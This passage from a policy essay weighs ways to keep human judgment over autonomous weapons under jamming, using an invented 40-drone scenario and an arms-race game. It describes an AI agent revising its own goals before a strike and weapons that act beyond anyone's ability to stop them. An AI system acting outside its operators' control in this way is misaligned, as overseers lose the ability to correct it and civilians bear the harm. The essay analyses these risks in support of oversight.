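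Some of the judgment can move even earlier, to the design stage. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, recommends a certification process that would open a weapon's design choices to review before the Pentagon awards a contract. The military and Congress would then have the same evidence about where they can trust the weapon and when it is most likely to fail.

Davidovic accepts that people need not act at every step, but argues that human judgment can be too far removed from a strike to serve its purpose. At a minimum, someone's judgment should be among the main things we would cite to explain and justify why that target was hit. Suppose a drone destroys a truck on an enemy airfield. If the commander sent it to destroy trucks on that airfield within ten minutes, the order explains much of why the truck was hit. If the commander instead told an AI agent to control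 the sector, and the agent spent an hour setting and revising its own goals before the strike, the order explains very little.

Supporters of early judgment can use Davidovic's test to set their limits. A simple weapon on a short mission in a small area could pass, but a weapon is less likely to pass if it searches for longer, over more ground, or with more freedom to interpret its instructions. Even a weapon that passes cannot respond to a ceasefire that begins after launch unless someone can still contact it. Early judgment can therefore only partly replace supervision, and it works best when little can change before the strike.

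### Only against objects, or only in defense

Another way to reduce the conflict is to restrict what autonomous weapons may attack, or where. The ICRC would allow them only against objects, and the Pentagon exempts many defensive weapons from its senior review. Ramos would restrict the setting, since sensors can tell objects apart much more easily in the sky than on a street in a war zone. A child crouching by the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

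Neither restriction separates lethal weapons from harmless ones. A weapon that targets only objects can still kill people, because a tank is an object with a crew inside. "Defense" can also be interpreted broadly. A general could say that drones hunting for missile launchers 50 kilometers beyond the front are protecting the troops behind it.

A stricter rule would combine the two and allow autonomy only in defense against uncrewed targets, such as shells, missiles and drones. A weapon under this rule would kill people only by accident, so premise 2 would hardly apply as long as the weapon worked properly. Accidents would still matter. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, believed they were firing at a missile. Somebody would therefore have to watch the weapon and keep friendly aircraft out of its way.

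This combined rule is easy to defend, and militaries already follow something close to it. But it avoids the conflict between autonomy and supervision by giving up attacks on hidden targets under jamming, the use that causes the conflict.

### Automating everything except target selection

A drone could take off, navigate, search, avoid obstacles and home in on a vehicle by itself while a person still picked the vehicle. Most of the well-documented autonomy in Ukraine is in homing. Ramos supports a similar division of labor, in which machines inform the decision to kill but do not make it. Soldiers may prefer it too. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow that found US military cadets were more willing to deploy alongside machines when humans directed the machines than when the machines gave the directions.

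Under premise 3 as it stands, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. Its supporters can answer that the military benefit matters more than the name, and that a drone that reaches its target despite jamming provides much of that benefit.

The objection that the person's choice may be a formality is harder to answer. If software has searched the area, discarded most of what it saw and ranked the rest, it may have more influence on the result than the person who clicks on the top entry. Davidovic's objection to AI agents applies here too. Showing operators the original images would help only if they looked at them.

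An operator also cannot choose a target that nobody has seen, so if jamming covers the whole area, this approach allows attacks only on targets that somebody found earlier. A military that adopts it will have to give up some missions. But the approach is clear, and an operator's choice of a particular vehicle is much easier to check afterwards than whether a commander's judgment was "appropriate".

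### Different supervision for different situations

The United States asks for "appropriate" levels of judgment, and the Geneva group has used the phrase "context-appropriate". Civilian designers reason the same way. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that how controllable a system should be depends heavily on where people use it, and that a factory may need high automation and little human control. By the same reasoning, a weapon in an empty stretch of ocean may need less supervision than one near a town.

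The danger is that the people who decide how much supervision a situation needs will often be the people who want to use the weapon. They may also fail to adjust the level of supervision when the situation changes, as happened with the Patriot's automatic mode in 2003.

Officials could deal with much of this by writing rules before the fighting starts. For example, a military could require an operator to approve every strike within two kilometers of a road that civilians use, but require only the ability to veto strikes in open country. It could also set a minimum level of supervision for all situations. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate draft would do this by requiring a way to intervene in or end an engagement.

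A minimum level of supervision makes the standard much more meaningful, but it also brings back the original problem. If every situation requires a working way to intervene, premise 4 applies everywhere and rules out weapons that search alone under jamming. If the minimum has an exception for jamming, it does not apply in the situation where people most disagree. Varying the level of supervision is sensible, but a government would still have to decide what to do about jamming.

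### Two scales instead of one

Engineers have long described automation with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 5, the computer acts if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, the computer acts and then reports the action to the person, and at level 10 it decides and acts without involving people. On this scale, any increase in a machine's autonomy reduces human control.

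The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects that trade-off. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate scales and argues that designers should often aim for a high level of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, but the user decides what to photograph and when. Shneiderman illustrates the four possible combinations with ways to give a hospital patient pain relief:

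| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | A machine picks the dose using sensors and the time of day |
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents another dose for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient, and staff monitor hundreds of pumps |

A drone in the bottom right corner might find vehicles, warn of nearby civilians and show why it had flagged each target, while its operator could choose a target, redirect the drone or recall it. Shneiderman presented the framework at a workshop for the Air Force Research Laboratories in July 2021, in slides titled *Human-Centered AI* (2021).

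The framework also makes it easier to see that militaries can automate too much or leave people too much control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls these errors over-automation and over-control. The Patriot shootdowns are examples of over-automation, a view Shneiderman shares. The crew of the USS Vincennes arguably had too much control, if they did reject a correct identification before shooting down the airliner.

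In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automation, describes the main difficulty with having both, which she calls the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over when they need to. Although autonomy and supervision can be rated on separate scales, a high score on one tends to lower the other in practice. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives a similar example from finance, where trading algorithms could destabilize a market before traders can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless.

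Shneiderman acknowledges that people find it hard to stay alert when they seldom have to act. Designers can give the operator regular work, such as choosing where to search next, or slow the attack down. These remedies are plausible when there is time. But Shneiderman lists defensive weapons alongside airbags and pacemakers as machines that must act too fast for anyone to control. For these, he asks for extremely careful design and extensive testing instead. His design principle that actions should be easy to reverse also cannot apply to a strike, as it can to photography, where the user can delete a bad picture and take another.

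Nor is there an agreed way to measure control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score out of 1, with these illustrative weights:

- 0.25 for understanding the system
- 0.25 for predicting its actions
- 0.30 for being able to override it
- 0.10 for having time to intervene
- 0.10 for being able to audit its decisions afterwards.

If jamming removes the override and the time to intervene, a weapon that is perfect in every other respect still scores 0.60. Nobody could stop this weapon, yet its score looks like a moderate amount of control. A military would do better to treat the override as a separate requirement, so that high scores elsewhere can't make up for its absence.

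Shneiderman's framework shows that more automation need not mean less human control. It helps with the problems of speed and numbers in some cases, because better software can let one person supervise more weapons. It cannot help with jamming unless engineers find a way to keep a communications link open.

### Letting better machines act alone

Some people would drop premise 2 wherever machines do better without supervision. Arkin's argument that robots might obey the law of war better than soldiers gives some support to this position. Ramos says that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, believes more data and computing power will close the remaining gaps in what AI can do in war, but Ramos disagrees. Young and Stanton, in *To automate or not to automate*, offer a more cautious principle for safety-critical systems in general: hold automation back until it can take over a task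 completely. Until then, people would keep doing the task themselves rather than spend years half-supervising a machine that is nearly good enough.

It would be wrong to insist on supervision that made more people die, but people who object to supervision on these grounds often overlook that even a mediocre supervisor with a veto can prevent strikes on civilians. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 10 of which would hit civilians. The supervisor vetoes five of those 10, and also vetoes 20 strikes on real tanks. Most of the vetoes were wrong, but strikes on civilians have fallen from 10 to five. A supervisor who can only veto strikes cannot add a wrong target, although a slow check might give civilians time to move close to a real one.

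Poor supervision of an attack therefore mostly lets tanks escape. Those tanks may go on to kill people, but the attacker can often try again. In missile defense, one mistaken veto could let a missile sink a ship, so the case for letting the machine act alone is much stronger there than in the offensive missions that militaries now want to automate.

Even for defense, someone would first have to make the missing comparison of human and machine errors while an enemy is trying to fool the machine, and repeat the comparison as the enemy adapts.

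### Banning weapons that act alone

At the other extreme, a government could keep premises 2 and 4 and ban any weapon that nobody can stop. According to *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers and 27,800 other people have signed an open letter calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argued before the November conference that the matter was urgent because armies had begun to use autonomous weapons in battle, including in Ukraine.

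Militaries have used weapons such as the Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy for decades, so opponents can reply that it is too late for a ban. This objection works mostly against a ban on all autonomous weapons. A ban only on weapons that act without supervision could leave the first three in service, because crews can watch them and switch them off. It would probably cover the Harpy when it hunts for radars on its own. Defenders of this narrower ban would have to say that militaries should give up such uses, and some would say so.

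A more serious objection is that a ban might lead commanders to use something worse. A commander who is forbidden to send drones to find tanks beside a road might order an artillery barrage instead. The law of war limits that too, but a lawful barrage could still kill more civilians than the drones would have. Supporters of a ban can answer that commanders will not always choose the barrage, and that an unsupervised weapon would also be used in places where nobody would have fired artillery. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

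### Forty drones in a jammed area

An invented case makes it easier to compare the seven positions. A commander has 40 drones, each of which can destroy one vehicle. Enemy tanks are hiding in a square five kilometers on each side. The mission lasts 30 minutes, and the enemy jams every communications link as soon as the drones enter the square. No civilian vehicles are there at launch, but a public road runs through the square, and drivers do not know that an attack is under way.

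Jamming does more than the number of drones to keep the operator from making the decision. If the links worked and each drone found one possible target, an operator who spent 30 seconds on each target could check all 40 in 20 minutes, provided the drones could wait.

The commander could try to make up for this by checking the surroundings before launch. A car at 60 kilometers an hour can travel 30 kilometers during the mission, so any car within 30 kilometers might enter the square before the end. If *d* is the distance a car can cover, the area to check, in square kilometers, is:

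25 + 20*d* + π*d*²

This comes to about 3,450 square kilometers for a 30-minute mission and about 204 for a five-minute mission, so the shorter time limit cuts the area to check by about 94%. The true areas would be smaller because roads bend.

Now suppose that a civilian vehicle enters every two and a half minutes, or 12 during the mission, that a drone examines each one once, and that the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 20 for a tank. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the drones hit at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. In a five-minute mission, only two vehicles enter, and the chance falls to about 10%. But mistakes by identical drones would probably not be independent. If the software confuses one model of truck with a tank, all 40 drones will make the same mistake, and a convoy of those trucks could lose several vehicles.

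| Position | Who decides what, and when | What the drones do | Errors nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the mission beforehand | The commander sets the area, duration and type of target before launch | All 40 search and attack | Strikes on civilian vehicles, on crews who are surrendering, or after a ceasefire |
| Only against objects | Governments set the rule in advance, and the commander applies it before launch | All 40 may attack, unless the rule also requires supervision, as the ICRC's would | The same errors |
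| Only in defense | Governments set the rule in advance | None attack | None by the drones |
| Everything except target selection | Operators pick individual tanks before the drones enter the square | Only drones with a chosen tank attack | A civilian car stops beside the tank, or a drone locks on to the wrong vehicle |
| Vary with the situation | Officials write the rules in advance, and the commander decides before launch which one applies | They attack if soldiers have closed the road, and otherwise break off | Civilians get past the roadblock |
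| Separate scales | Designers decide what a drone does without a link, and operators pick or veto while a link lasts | They attack if a relay defeats the jamming, and otherwise hold their fire | Mistakes that an operator notices too late |
| Better machines act alone | Testers compare machines with people before fielding, and the commander decides on the launch | All 40 attack if they have done better | The same errors as judging beforehand, including any software fault that all 40 share |
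| Ban | Governments decide before anyone builds the drones | None attack | None by the drones |

The positions differ mainly over what a drone should do when it loses its link. If it holds its fire, jamming can defeat the whole attack. If it continues the attack, nobody can correct it for up to 30 minutes. This trade-off remains whether the standard calls for "judgment", "control" or "command".

A commander can still reduce the number of drones to which this choice applies. If scouts have already found 15 tanks, operators can assign 15 drones to them without an unsupervised search. For the other 25 drones, the commander could close the road, limit the search to five minutes, or keep them on the ground. Sending all 40 for the full 30 minutes with the road open would be hard to justify under any position that still values supervision, because the commander knows that civilians may arrive and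 that nobody will be able to react.

### Will competition wear supervision away?

A government could adopt one of these positions, write it down consistently and still abandon it during an arms race. The argument goes like this:

1. In some fights, a weapon that waits for a person will lose to one that does not.
2. Each side therefore has a reason to shorten the wait.
3. Neither side has to change its published rule. An operator's time to veto an attack could shrink from 60 seconds to ten and then to two, and the operator could still "intervene".
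4. In the end, supervision exists only on paper.

Sparrow expected something like this in 2007. The United States predicted in 2018 that more situations would favor autonomous functions, and Hegseth sees moving too slowly as the greater risk. These statements show that the pressure exists, but not that it has already removed much supervision. According to the ICRC, people still supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time.

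A simple game shows why the pressure is hard to resist. The invented numbers are how well off each country is, ours first and the rival's second:

| | Rival keeps supervision | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep supervision** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We drop it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country gains a point by dropping supervision, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and end up with 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept it.

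This also supports a reply based on mutual interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws on Thomas Schelling's point that even enemies have common interests. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their ballistic missile defenses and eliminated a class of nuclear missiles because both feared an unstable arms race more than they valued those weapons. In a crisis today, neither side would want a war to start because two autonomous boats had misinterpreted each other's movements.

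The game may also exaggerate how much a country gains by dropping supervision. Unsupervised weapons can hit their owner's forces, which is why American commanders restricted the Patriot in the middle of a war. If each side would get only 2 by dropping supervision while the other kept it, each would do best to keep supervision as long as the other did. But each would still drop it if it expected the other to, so each would need some way of knowing what the other was doing.

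Verification is much harder for software than for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure neutrons from the warheads of two Soviet missiles to tell them apart, though they looked identical from the outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that waits for approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave. Research on what happens inside AI models has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Private companies also lead the development of AI, and the technology can change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Even nuclear arms control has weakened, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

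Inspectors could still check some physical limits. A drone whose battery lasts ten minutes cannot search for an hour, whatever software it runs, although its owner might later fit a larger battery. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation and do not require agreed limits. Rival navies could, for instance, tell each other where their autonomous boats were operating and set up a way to contact each other after an accident. This could keep an accident from leading to war, though it would not prove that anyone was supervising the boats.

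States would also need a forum for agreeing on such measures. Løvold concludes from the November conference that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to work outside the CCW. They could probably agree on stronger rules that way, but without the United States and Russia those rules would do little to reduce competition between the countries most likely to drop supervision.

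A government can check its own forces without a rival's permission. Its military could record how much time the operator had to stop each engagement and report the figures to the legislature in secret. If the typical time fell from 60 seconds to two, legislators would at least know, even if the wording of the policy had not changed.
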